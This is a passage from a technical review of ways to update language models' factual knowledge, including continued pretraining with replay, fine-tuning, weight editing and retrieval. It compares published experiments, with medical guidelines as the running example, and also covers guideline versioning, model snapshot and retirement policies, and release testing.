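Replay prevented most of the forgetting of older web text. It also helped with mathematics and NumPy, which change slowly and were already covered in the early crawls, but it hurt performance on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 to 2015 taught the model nothing about it and took up training time. By the same reasoning, replay should help more with anatomy than with a cancer treatment that several trials are still testing.

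The best compromise on general web text combined half replay with a lower peak learning rate each month. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The combination brought the score on older web text to −0.002, about level with the retrained series, and the score on the newest month to 0.016, which is better. In total, the monthly model trained on 440 billion tokens and the seven retrained models on 1.16 trillion, so the monthly model needed 2.6 times less computing.

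That saving applies only if a developer wants a current model throughout the eleven years. The last of the retrained models used only 220 billion tokens, so a developer who needed just one model in July 2024 would have done better to train it from scratch. When the monthly model also had only 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the retrained series on both old and new web text. No method of updating beat retraining on every test. The time-based tests measured only perplexity because Li and colleagues found accuracy tests too noisy for models of this size.

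### Updating six existing models

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models' answers to true/false and multiple-choice questions generated by software from daily news. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight.

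Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Five also improved on events before the cutoff, by an average of 0.027. Every model's average score on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original. The largest loss on any one test was 0.06, on a test of common sense. The OLMo 2 models, which learned a lot from the news, lost the most on that test.

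This looks very different from the collapse in the digits experiment, where each new task contained nothing from the previous ones. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each new web crawl were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. Öncel and colleagues argue that the revisited pages act as unplanned replay. They did not run a version without those pages, so this remains an inference, though it fits the other evidence well.

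Some of the 0.043 improvement may not come from newly learned facts. As a check, Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the training data, which the models could not have read. Five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised pages. But it also means that a model can gain about two-thirds as much on events it has never read about, perhaps because it has better background knowledge or has become better at this kind of question. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions.

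### What the averages hide

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Öncel and colleagues therefore counted the questions that each model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and those that went the other way. These are the percentages for events after the cutoff:

| Model | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
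| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

For every 1,000 true/false questions, OLMo2-7B corrected 253 of its earlier wrong answers but got 131 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, but the model became worse for users who relied on any of those 131 answers.

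Across 191 combinations of model, settings and test, gains and losses rose together. The line that fits them best is:

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

Each additional right answer came with the loss of about 0.6 of an existing one. On the line, gains equal losses when the share gained is 0.025/0.40, or about 6%, and an update that gains less than that will on average lose more right answers than it gains. Of the actual combinations, 82% gained more than they lost.

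A model can lose an answer by guessing rather than by forgetting a fact. If it guessed at random on true/false questions both before and after the update, it would gain 25% of the answers and lose 25% without learning or forgetting anything. Guessing probably explains part of the true/false figures, and the lower multiple-choice figures are consistent with this. An answer that was right last month and is wrong now is still a side effect for the user, whatever the cause.

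### Learning rate, LoRA and preference training

The learning rate is the developer's main control over gains and losses. Öncel and colleagues tried nine rates on Gemma-3-1B. The model answered questions about news best at a peak rate of 0.00003 and much worse at 0.0003, but its average score on the general tests was still rising at the higher rate. A developer who tuned the update on general tests alone could therefore choose a rate that harms the model's factual knowledge.

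Training on more text made little difference. A broader set of 40 billion tokens helped only one of the three models trained on it, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. Short, regular updates may therefore work as well as long ones.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, did nearly as well as full training when the added set was large enough. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score for recent events rose from 0.484 to 0.534 with LoRA and to 0.540 with full training. LoRA took just as long but used less memory, and the developer can undo the update by removing the added weights.

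LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, the LoRA version learned less than the fully trained one and forgot more. Keeping the original weights makes an update easy to reverse, but the added LoRA weights can change any answer while they are in use.

Öncel and colleagues also put two of the updated models through the later stages of training. The gains remained after instruction fine-tuning. The models then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people preferred. DPO improved the updated OLMo2-7B's answers about news and slightly worsened those of the updated Llama-3.1-8B, but had little effect on either model without the update. Two models are too few to explain the difference, but the results show that a developer has to test a model's factual knowledge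 again after the last stage.

### Choosing what to replay

Continued pretraining can still severely damage a model when there is no large web crawl to provide accidental replay. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained a finished chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only on sentences that had changed between two versions of Wikipedia. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6% to 38.8%. Its accuracy on questions about the changed text rose from about 40% to 42%, which could be due to chance.

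Replay made the chatbot worse at mathematics. When randomly chosen old examples filled a fifth of each batch, its GSM8K score fell to 6.8%. This result comes from a single training run and contradicts most other work on replay. Atreya and colleagues suggest interference as the cause but have no direct evidence for it. Another possibility is that the chatbot stopped writing answers in the expected form. The two tests on which its scores collapsed usually require written answers, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 57.5% to 50.0%.

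Their own method kept the GSM8K score at 76.7%. It is modeled on flashcard programs, which bring back difficult cards sooner than easy ones. Each time an example comes up, the software uses the model's perplexity on it to judge how well the model remembers it. A well-remembered example might return after 1 training step, then 6, then 15, then 38. If the model has forgotten it, the interval goes back to 1.

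With this method, a smaller model's accuracy on old Wikipedia facts was 49.6% when old examples made up 20% of each batch, but about 23% when they made up 5% or 35%. This gap suggests that the proportion of old examples needs careful tuning or that results vary a lot between runs.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the amount of replay follow from measured forgetting. Their method scores every candidate text by how much worse the current model predicts it than a reference model does:

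score = current model's loss − reference model's loss

Each text's score is the current model's loss on it minus a reference model's loss, where loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. For old text, the reference is the model before the update, so the score measures forgetting. For new text, the reference is a copy that has already trained thoroughly on the new material, so the score measures what remains to be learned. The highest-scoring texts go into the next batch. For example, a new legal document with a current loss of 2.4 and a reference loss of 2.0 scores 0.4, so it takes priority over an old web page with losses of 2.1 and 1.9, which scores 0.2. Once the model has learned the document, the page may score higher.

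The method caused 43% less forgetting than a fixed 10% share of replay when a model with 12 billion weights was trained on legal text, and it adapted the model equally well. It also worked when the researchers lacked the model's original training data and substituted another developer's, although the advantage on tests of ability was then smaller. The method requires extra computing to train the reference copy and score the candidates.

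*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules replay by how far the model's weights have moved, because 100 training steps at a high learning rate change a model more than 100 at a low one. On three collections of language tasks, it scored about one percentage point above the best earlier method. The tasks were mostly classification and following instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about keeping facts current.

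These schedules try to reverse all forgetting, even when the old text is wrong. As a model learns the 2025 advice on watch-and-wait, it should become worse at predicting the 2021 advice. Both the flashcard method and Replay on Demand would count that as forgetting and replay the 2021 text. An operator would have to remove superseded documents from the replay collection, or label them with their dates, before the schedule starts.

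### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on a short list of new facts makes its other answers less accurate, although it seems a more direct way to update the model. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it had previously answered correctly. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

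| Training | New facts | Other known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts only, all weights | not taught | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | at least 93 | 91 |

As the model absorbed the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%, which it had reached while learning the question format. Training on familiar questions caused no such drop, so the new facts were the cause. Training only the attention layers avoided the drop, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

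Self-distillation did much better. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on familiar questions and saved a copy. In the main training, they added a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × difference from the copy's predictions

With λ = 1, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points. With LoRA and with several penalties on changes to the weights, that accuracy was 78% to 84%, close to the result with ordinary fine-tuning.

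The harm depended on what the new facts were about. When the researchers taught the model facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Similar names have similar internal representations, so learning about one disturbs the others. ROME edits spread to similar subjects for much the same reason. In medicine, new drugs often resemble older ones in name and use, so a model that learns about a new drug may be most likely to make mistakes about its closest alternatives.

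The mix of new and familiar facts also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a year of birth, year of death, university and subject studied. They then fine-tuned a model on data in which all the facts about one of these attributes were new and the facts about the other three were familiar. On people already familiar to the model, accuracy fell by more than half for the attribute with new facts. It also fell for the other attributes and for real facts from Wikidata.

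Even a few new facts did serious harm if they were the only examples of their type, but the damage was much smaller when the model also saw familiar facts about the same attribute. After training on only new facts of a type, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question, as if the name no longer helped find the answer. Adding a little familiar material near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy.

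A developer who fine-tunes a model on changed recommendations should therefore include unchanged ones from the same guideline. However, both experiments added facts the models lacked rather than replacing old ones, so the results show the damage to other answers but not whether a superseded answer would disappear.

### Why training can't be aimed at one recommendation

Model editing can target a single fact, and a retrieval system can replace a single document. In continued pretraining, the developer chooses only the text, and every token in it affects the weights. A recommendation with its conditions might take 200 tokens, or one part in 30 million of a 6-billion-token update. The developer could repeat it thousands of times, but this is close to fine-tuning on a single fact and risks the same damage.

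The rest of the text may favour the old advice, since older pages on a subject often outnumber newer ones. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each month but not between months, as did the makers of the crawl data that Öncel and colleagues used. A hospital leaflet that stays online for a year can therefore appear in the training data many times. If 40 such pages give the old advice and 5 give the new, the model trains on the old advice eight times as often, even though every crawl in the update is new.

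Li and colleagues point out that removing duplicates across months may delete an updated page in which only a few facts have changed, since the page looks almost identical to its earlier version. Removing them from the other dataset also left worse text. As future work, Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to the training documents, which might help a model tell the versions apart.

Full retraining gives the developer more control but has the same imbalance. The web text for GPT-6 Astra goes back to 2013, and OpenAI also trained it on text written by earlier models, including GPT-5.4. That text may repeat facts that were current when those models were trained. A developer could leave the 2021 rectal cancer guideline out of the training data, but would also have to find every page that paraphrases it.

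Training can change any of a model's answers, so testing only the new recommendation would miss most of the side effects. In the experiment by Öncel and colleagues, the six models stopped correctly answering between 8.5% and 13.1% of the true/false questions about events before their cutoffs, although nobody had intended to change those answers.

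## Experiments that compare editing, retrieval and training

Studies that test editing, retrieval and training on the same facts differ on which works best. In a test on half a million changes to Wikidata, retrieval did best by a wide margin. In a test on cancer guidelines, it did worse than every form of fine-tuning. Much of the difference arises because the researchers gave their retrieval systems very different material, asked different kinds of question after the update and counted different things as damage.

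### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a benchmark called WikiBigEdit by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Software turned each new or changed entry into a question with a short answer, which produced 506,035 questions in eight batches. The benchmark also includes rewordings, versions in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and questions about similar facts that the update should not change. Some questions require combining two entries. For example, to name the company that makes the product podcasts are named after, a model needs one entry that links podcasts to the iPod and another that links the iPod to Apple.

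The five models tested had about 7 or 8 billion weights each and initially got about 82% of the questions wrong. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within a few hundred edits. With WISE, accuracy rose at first but gradually fell back to its starting level over the first 10,000 edits.

Retrieval did far better. The researchers stored each question with its answer, and the system added the two closest entries to the model's input. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions, 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on the versions in character. Answering took at most twice as long. Accuracy on rewordings from earlier batches fell as the memory grew, because the system had more entries from which to pick the closest two. Accuracy on two-step questions hardly improved. These questions leave out the link between the two facts (here, the iPod), and the search found both entries in only 10% of cases.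 Even when it found both, the models often failed to combine them.

Fine-tuning with LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, after which accuracy fell to its starting level or below. The researchers largely prevented this decline by merging the newly trained LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch. The merged model learned less at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. Merging performed best over the whole sequence among the methods that don't slow the model's answers.

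The test was unusually easy for retrieval because its memory held the test questions themselves, whereas an operator's document collection rarely contains the user's question. The 78.6% for rewordings is a fairer figure, but even there the memory held a near copy of each question with its answer.

The editing methods might perform better today, because the study did not include AlphaEdit and predates norm anchoring, which makes long runs of edits less damaging. Some of the "updates" are old facts newly added to the database, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser. A model that never learned such a fact has no outdated answer to replace, so these questions test learning more than correction.

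### The same cancer guidelines, taught in different ways

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, used guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. They showed current recommendations to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and kept the ones it rejected. Another model then wrote 2,530 patient cases based on these recommendations. All eight authors work for Xunfei Healthcare Technology, part of the Chinese AI company iFlytek. They compared their own training material with other people's methods, so they may have tuned their own more carefully.

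They mainly asked how to present an update during fine-tuning, and they wrote the same cases in four formats. In the short-answer format, the model reads a case and writes the recommendation with its reasons. In multiple select, it picks every correct option from a list. In fill-in-the-blank, it supplies a missing drug, threshold or decision. In extended matching, several related cases share one list of options, and the model matches each case to its answer.

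To test the result, the researchers built SEER-Bench from SEER, an American cancer registry. Each of its 1,992 cases describes a patient but omits one part of the cancer's stage: the extent of the tumour, the spread to lymph nodes, the spread to distant organs or the overall stage. The model must supply the missing part. A stricter score also requires correct reasoning. To check for side effects, they used HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to real clinicians' chats, with a maximum score of 1.

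| Method | Correct stage (%) | Correct stage and reasoning (%) | Clinical conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answer | 62.7 | 52.1 | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, multiple select | 61.7 | 55.1 | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuning, fill-in-the-blank | 61.5 | 50.9 | 0.237 |
| Retrieval, plain | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
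| Retrieval, CARE (compresses the retrieved text) | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.195 |
| Editing, RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
| Editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

Extended matching beat the other formats by 2.1 to 3.3 points on staging, more than chance would explain. Giving those formats about 2.7 times as much training text did not close the gap. The score fell to 62.5% when unrelated cases shared one list of options, so the benefit seems to come from having to tell similar cases apart.

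The comparison with RECIPE is less clear. RECIPE turns each fact into a short trained prompt and attaches it to matching questions, so it is partly a retrieval method. It scored one point below extended matching on staging. Huang and colleagues did not test this difference, but the margins of error in their other comparisons are nearly two points either way. RECIPE's reasoning was clearly worse. About 77% of its correct answers came with correct reasoning, compared with 92% for extended matching and 88% for the model before any update.

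SEER-Bench is also a weak test of whether a model has stopped using superseded advice. The training cases covered guideline recommendations in general, including treatment, while the test covers only staging. Using an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only 2.5% of cases, about 50 patients. On these, extended matching scored 62% and the original model 56%, a difference of three patients. The overall gain of seven points is therefore mainly evidence that the model became better at staging.

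The paper's check on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a more serious problem. All 18 of its staging scores are exactly 0.4 points higher than the corresponding scores for Qwen3-4B. Two different models would not produce that pattern. The Llama scores are also inconsistent with the paper's significance tests, which put the lead of extended matching over multiple select at 2.8 points, while the difference between the scores is 3.1. The Llama results can't count as a replication, so another group needs to replicate the Qwen results.

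### How much help the search system had

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 12 methods and five models of 4 or 8 billion weights. Its updates come from cancer trials, and each states whether one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from another for a given cancer and outcome. The researchers applied 283 updates from 2025 onwards in 48 weekly batches.

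After each batch, they asked increasingly demanding questions: the original question, a rewording, and the same comparison with the two treatments swapped. They then asked for an open comparison of the treatments, and finally asked for a treatment plan without naming either one. The table shows the average change from the unmodified models, in percentage points, calculated from the published results. A language model graded the answers for the last two columns.

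| Method | Original question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Open comparison | Treatment plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMOIR (edits in an added memory) | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| SEEKR (LoRA with replay) | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| Keyword retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
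| Correct abstract supplied | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model received the right document. Keyword search put the right trial abstract in its top three results for 40% of the original questions, but almost never did for treatment plans, because those requests mention a disease and its setting but no drug. When the researchers supplied the correct abstract, the models improved on every kind of question. Nothing else produced a real improvement in open comparisons or treatment plans. The 40-point gain is probably a best case, since an abstract that names the two treatments is also a strong hint about what to recommend.

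Poor search does not fully explain the results. The search found the right abstract for 49% of the reworded questions, more than for the originals, but accuracy on the reworded ones did not rise. Thede, Atri and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the search's sensitivity to wording, but that explanation doesn't fit these figures.

Retrieval's results in these studies depended mostly on how hard the right text was to find, which varied widely. In WikiBigEdit, the memory contained the question and its answer. Ren and colleagues searched a store that held only the new facts. Huang and colleagues searched guideline passages, and Thede, Atri and colleagues searched decades of trial abstracts for one particular trial. In ChronoEvo, Zeng and colleagues supplied the relevant text directly, without a search.

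A fourth comparison, *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026), fits this pattern. Liu and colleagues collected dated facts from 2024 and 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a given day, and let the retrieval system search them. On single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% without an update, 3% with ROME, 8% with MEMIT, 11% with WISE, 71% with LoRA and 80% with retrieval.

On questions that combined facts from several dates, LoRA scored 4% and retrieval 40%. LoRA had taught the model many of the separate facts, but the model could rarely combine them. Chronos, the researchers' own system, arranges the retrieved facts on a timeline before the model answers, and it scored 64%.

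### Why the studies disagree about side effects

MedKIT recorded retrieval's loss of general ability as zero by definition, because the weights don't change. Huang and colleagues instead tested the model with retrieval switched on, and its score for clinical conversation fell from 0.247 to 0.177. Their system added three guideline passages to each question and told the model to answer from them, which is unhelpful when a clinician is asking about something else. RECIPE also leaves the original weights alone, so its even lower score must come from what it adds to the input.

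Liu, Cao and Li found a larger effect in a much larger model. GPT-4o answered 61% of questions about events before 2024 correctly on its own, but only 10% with ordinary retrieval. The retrieval collection held nothing from before 2024, so the model was probably relying on passages that could not contain the answer. Chronos avoids this by first having the model list relevant earlier events from memory. GPT-4o scored 64% on the older questions with that step and 6% without it.

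Unlike damage to the weights, this kind of harm disappears when the operator turns retrieval off. But it affects users while retrieval is on, so an operator should test the whole system on old and unrelated questions, even if nobody has changed the model.

For methods that change the weights, the results depend heavily on the number of separate rounds of updating. In MedKIT, with 48 rounds, general knowledge and reasoning fell by 79% with AlphaEdit and 36% with MEMIT, compared with 4% to 5% for the three LoRA methods. But in *MixSD* (2026), which used false facts from the MQuAKE dataset, MEMIT left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, though only 53% to 70% of its edits succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the facts but badly damaged its other abilities.

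*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also favours editing. It tested models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After 500 edits with an adapted MEMIT, one such model scored 76.2 on six general tests, compared with 76.3 before. The edits also carried over to rewordings better than changes made by restricted fine-tuning. Both experiments appear to have used MEMIT in large batches, which suit it best, so it may work well for a developer with one large set of corrections but not for one who makes a few every week.

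The number of rounds probably also explains why the results for merging differ between WikiBigEdit and MedKIT. In WikiBigEdit, LoRA with merging caused little forgetting over eight very large batches. In MedKIT, where a weekly batch held about six facts, the same method raised accuracy by 39 points on the newest batch but by only 16 on earlier ones. SEEKR, which replays earlier updates, did better, with gains of 51 and 30 points. An operator who corrects each fact as it changes, as a living guideline does, would be making frequent, small updates like MedKIT's, the less favourable conditions for merging.

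*MMKU-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, found that replacing known facts did more damage than adding unknown ones. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues may therefore understate the harm from a real correction. In *MMKU-Bench*, WISE preserved general ability best, while most kinds of fine-tuning reduced it. But WISE learned little in WikiBigEdit and MedKIT.

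An outdated test can make a good update look harmful. Huang and colleagues also tested models on MedGUIDE, whose questions are based on 2024 guidelines. Experts found that 92% of its liver cancer questions were still consistent with current advice, but only 44% of its lung cancer questions were. Training with extended matching raised the liver score from 63.1% to 82.1% and lowered the lung score from 32.7% to 23.2%. A developer who looked only at the lung score might have rejected a successful update. AlphaEdit lowered both scores, which looks more like real damage.

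### Results that hold despite the differences

The standard versions of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did badly wherever researchers applied small updates over many rounds. The updates covered database entries, news events and cancer trials, and the models came from several families. Researchers did not test the newer protections against collapse in these comparisons, so the result doesn't extend to them.

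Every study that tested whether models could use a new fact also found this much harder than learning it. Training helped models with reworded versions of new facts and, to some extent, with swapped comparisons. It did not improve open comparisons or treatment plans in MedKIT, and it hardly helped Llama combine facts from different dates. Supplying the right text helped both with these MedKIT tasks and with combining facts, though less when the model had to find several pieces at once.

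LoRA was the most dependable method for putting many facts into the weights. Retrieval is usually as good as LoRA or better when the right text is in the input, but it can be nearly useless with ordinary search over a large medical collection.

These results come mainly from small models. In the four studies that compared all three approaches, the researchers edited or trained only models with at most 14 billion weights, and tested larger ones only with retrieval or without any update. Size may matter a great deal. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without any update scored 65.1% on staging, slightly above the best version of Qwen3-4B, and twice as high on clinical conversation. For someone running a small model, switching to a newer and larger one might help more than any of these updates.

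The methods also differ in how quickly the updated model answers questions. Thede, Atri and colleagues measured the time needed to answer all the test questions about one update. Most methods that work with vLLM, a standard program for running models quickly, took roughly 2 to 10 seconds. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR, which don't work with it, took 100 to 500 seconds. Better software could remove much of that gap. For now, the gap matters more than the time taken to make the update, since an operator makes an update once and users may ask thousands of questions afterwards.

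The table combines these findings with the earlier results on each method. Continued pretraining has its own row because its largest test, TiC-LM, did not measure whether individual corrections succeeded.

| Method | Speed of update | Success on the updated fact | Spread to related facts | Side effects | Running cost | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing the weights (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Seconds per fact | Often high at first, poor after many rounds | Some rewordings, little else | Severe after many rounds | None added | Restore saved weights |
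| Editing through an added memory (GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR) | Up to a few minutes per fact | High for GRACE and MEMOIR on the exact question, low for WISE | None for GRACE, rewordings for MEMOIR | Small to moderate | Much slower answers with present software | Remove the memory |
| Retrieval | Almost immediate | High if the search finds the right text | Good with the right text, poor without it | Weights unharmed, but irrelevant or old passages spoil answers | Longer input, up to twice the answering time | Restore or remove the document |
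| Fine-tuning with LoRA | One training run per batch | High | Rewordings and some swapped comparisons | Usually mild, but earlier updates fade | None added if merged into the weights | Remove the added weights or restore a saved copy |
| Continued pretraining | One long run on billions of tokens | Modest, and hard to aim at one fact | Some general improvement on recent events | Right answers lost across many subjects | None added | Restore the previous model |

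## Version records, release tests and rollback

An operator can undo most updates, but only after noticing the harm they caused and only if the earlier version still exists. Guideline developers keep version records for each recommendation, while companies that run language models keep them for whole models, which makes it harder to find out when a particular answer changed.

### What a living guideline records

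Readers of a living recommendation need to know when somebody last checked it and what came of the check. Schünemann (2023), in *Quenching the thirst for access to Living guidelines*, suggests giving four items with each recommendation, besides its strength and the certainty of the evidence:

- the date up to which the developers have searched for evidence
- whether the panel modified the recommendation when it last looked at it
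- whether this is the latest version
- a link to the latest version, if there is a newer one

A "latest version" label is unreliable because it stays on old copies. A PDF that a hospital saved in 2021 will still carry the label in 2026, so a permanent link to the current version is safer.

The Australian Living Evidence Consortium asks developers to mark new and changed text visibly and to attach a changelog listing the changes since the previous version. It suggests numbering versions as software companies do, with 2.0 for a major update and 2.1 for a minor one. An update is major if it adds a recommendation or changes the direction or strength of an existing one. It is minor if it only adds new searches, new studies that don't change the advice, or small changes of wording. Changing "we suggest" to "we recommend" is major because it changes the recommendation's strength, but benchmarks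 such as TempoMed-Bench mostly exclude such changes.

There is no standard for this distinction, and version numbers vary a lot. In 2022, the consortium's COVID-19 guideline had reached version 57, while its arthritis guideline was at version 1.15. An approved version and a draft for public comment may also be online at the same time, so developers have to label both clearly.

### Retiring old advice

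Developers eventually stop maintaining a guideline. *Retiring a clinical guideline*, an Irish study by Larkin, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), compared 16 handbooks from guideline organisations. Fifteen covered how to decide whether to retire a guideline, but only seven covered how to announce the retirement or how to label or store the guideline afterwards. The table shows how much practice differs.

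| Organisation | What readers find after retirement |
| --- | --- |
| Association of Scientific Medical Societies in Germany | Nothing (the association keeps a copy for the guideline's developers) |
| Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network | The title, marked "withdrawn", and the reason, but no text |
| American College of Physicians | The document, in an "inactive" section of the website |
| NHMRC in Australia (2025 draft) | The document in an archive, with a notice inside the front cover |
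| American Society for Radiation Oncology | The original document, and a short article explaining its status |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | A topic normally listed as "active" until at least five years after the recommendation, then as "inactive" or "referred" |

These differences affect anyone who collects guidelines for a retrieval system. Deleting the text from one website leaves copies elsewhere and makes questions about past treatment harder to answer. A notice inside the front cover stays with the document, but software that splits the document into passages will separate the notice from the recommendations, so the operator has to copy the status into every passage. A system that reads the Task Force's label could treat a topic as current after the Task Force has dropped it.

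A retired guideline may still be correct. Organisations usually retire a guideline because it has passed an expiry date of five to ten years, a newer one has replaced it, practice has moved on or they have other priorities. Some also retire a guideline because it has succeeded and almost everyone follows it. If an operator removed such advice from a model, the answers would get worse. Larkin and colleagues recommend stating the reason for retirement in the document, which would help an operator tell these cases apart.

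Developers can also take a guideline out of living mode without retiring it. In that case, the Australian consortium wants them to state that the guideline is no longer living, how long it was living, and how often they will update it from now on.

### Model names that stay fixed and names that move

Companies that build products on a language model usually access it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. Each request names a model. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, a fixed copy of the model, while others refer to the newest version.

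Snapshots make it possible to measure how a model has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Their first test contained only primes and showed a much larger fall. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the model had mainly switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite". A test containing only changed facts, such as TempoMed-Bench, can likewise make a shift in the model's usual answer look like a change in ability.

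The main developers now offer both kinds of name:

| Developer | Fixed names | Moving names | Minimum notice before retirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Every model ID | Short aliases for some older models | 60 days |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews |
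| Google | "Stable" names, such as gemini-3.6-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Two weeks for previews |

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind a model ID and gives each new version a new ID. An undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 also identifies a fixed snapshot, though some users assume it points to the newest version. In 2025, Anthropic still moved its aliases to each new snapshot, typically within a week of release.

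Google changes the model behind a "latest" name with every release, and promises two weeks' notice only for "breaking changes". In an older version of the page describing this policy, Google did not limit the notice to breaking changes. A different answer to a medical question would probably not count as a breaking change, because the customer's software would keep running.

OpenAI updates chat-latest to match the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its introduction on May 28, 2026, and later model changes on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Customers can see when the model changed, but the entries don't list what changed, including which facts. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

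A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety filters, occasionally alter a model's answers slightly. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. An operator should therefore record the date of every test as well as the name of the model.

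### When a model is retired

Anyone with a copy of a retired guideline can still read it, but customers normally can't use a retired commercial model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1, a snapshot from August 5, 2025, was available for exactly one year. It also shows that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice, the minimum, that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. A customer who moves to the recommended replacement in December and finds a problem can go back to Opus 4.5 for only a few weeks.

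Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons when it retires them. It has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Google Cloud publishes release and retirement dates for its models, and requests to retired models typically fail.

OpenAI promises longer notice for most models, but in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When it retires a model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform. A hospital that had used it to train a model on its corrections would lose that model when OpenAI retired the base model, and could not repeat the training on the replacement. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its evaluation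 service. Operators should keep their test questions in their own files, because they will still need them after the model and the evaluation service are gone.

The retirement notices can also change after publication. Anthropic's entry for September 4, 2024, recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 1, but the Haiku snapshot dates from October 2025, so someone has revised the entry since, without marking the change on the page. Under the Australian consortium's rules, a guideline developer would have labelled it.

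### Designing a release test

Before users get an updated model, the operator should test it alongside the version it will replace. Checking the edited facts is not enough, because a broken model can still get a perfect edit score, as Anand showed. The table uses the change to the Korean obesity guideline to illustrate five groups of questions. The pass marks are only examples, and an operator should set stricter ones where a wrong answer could do more harm.

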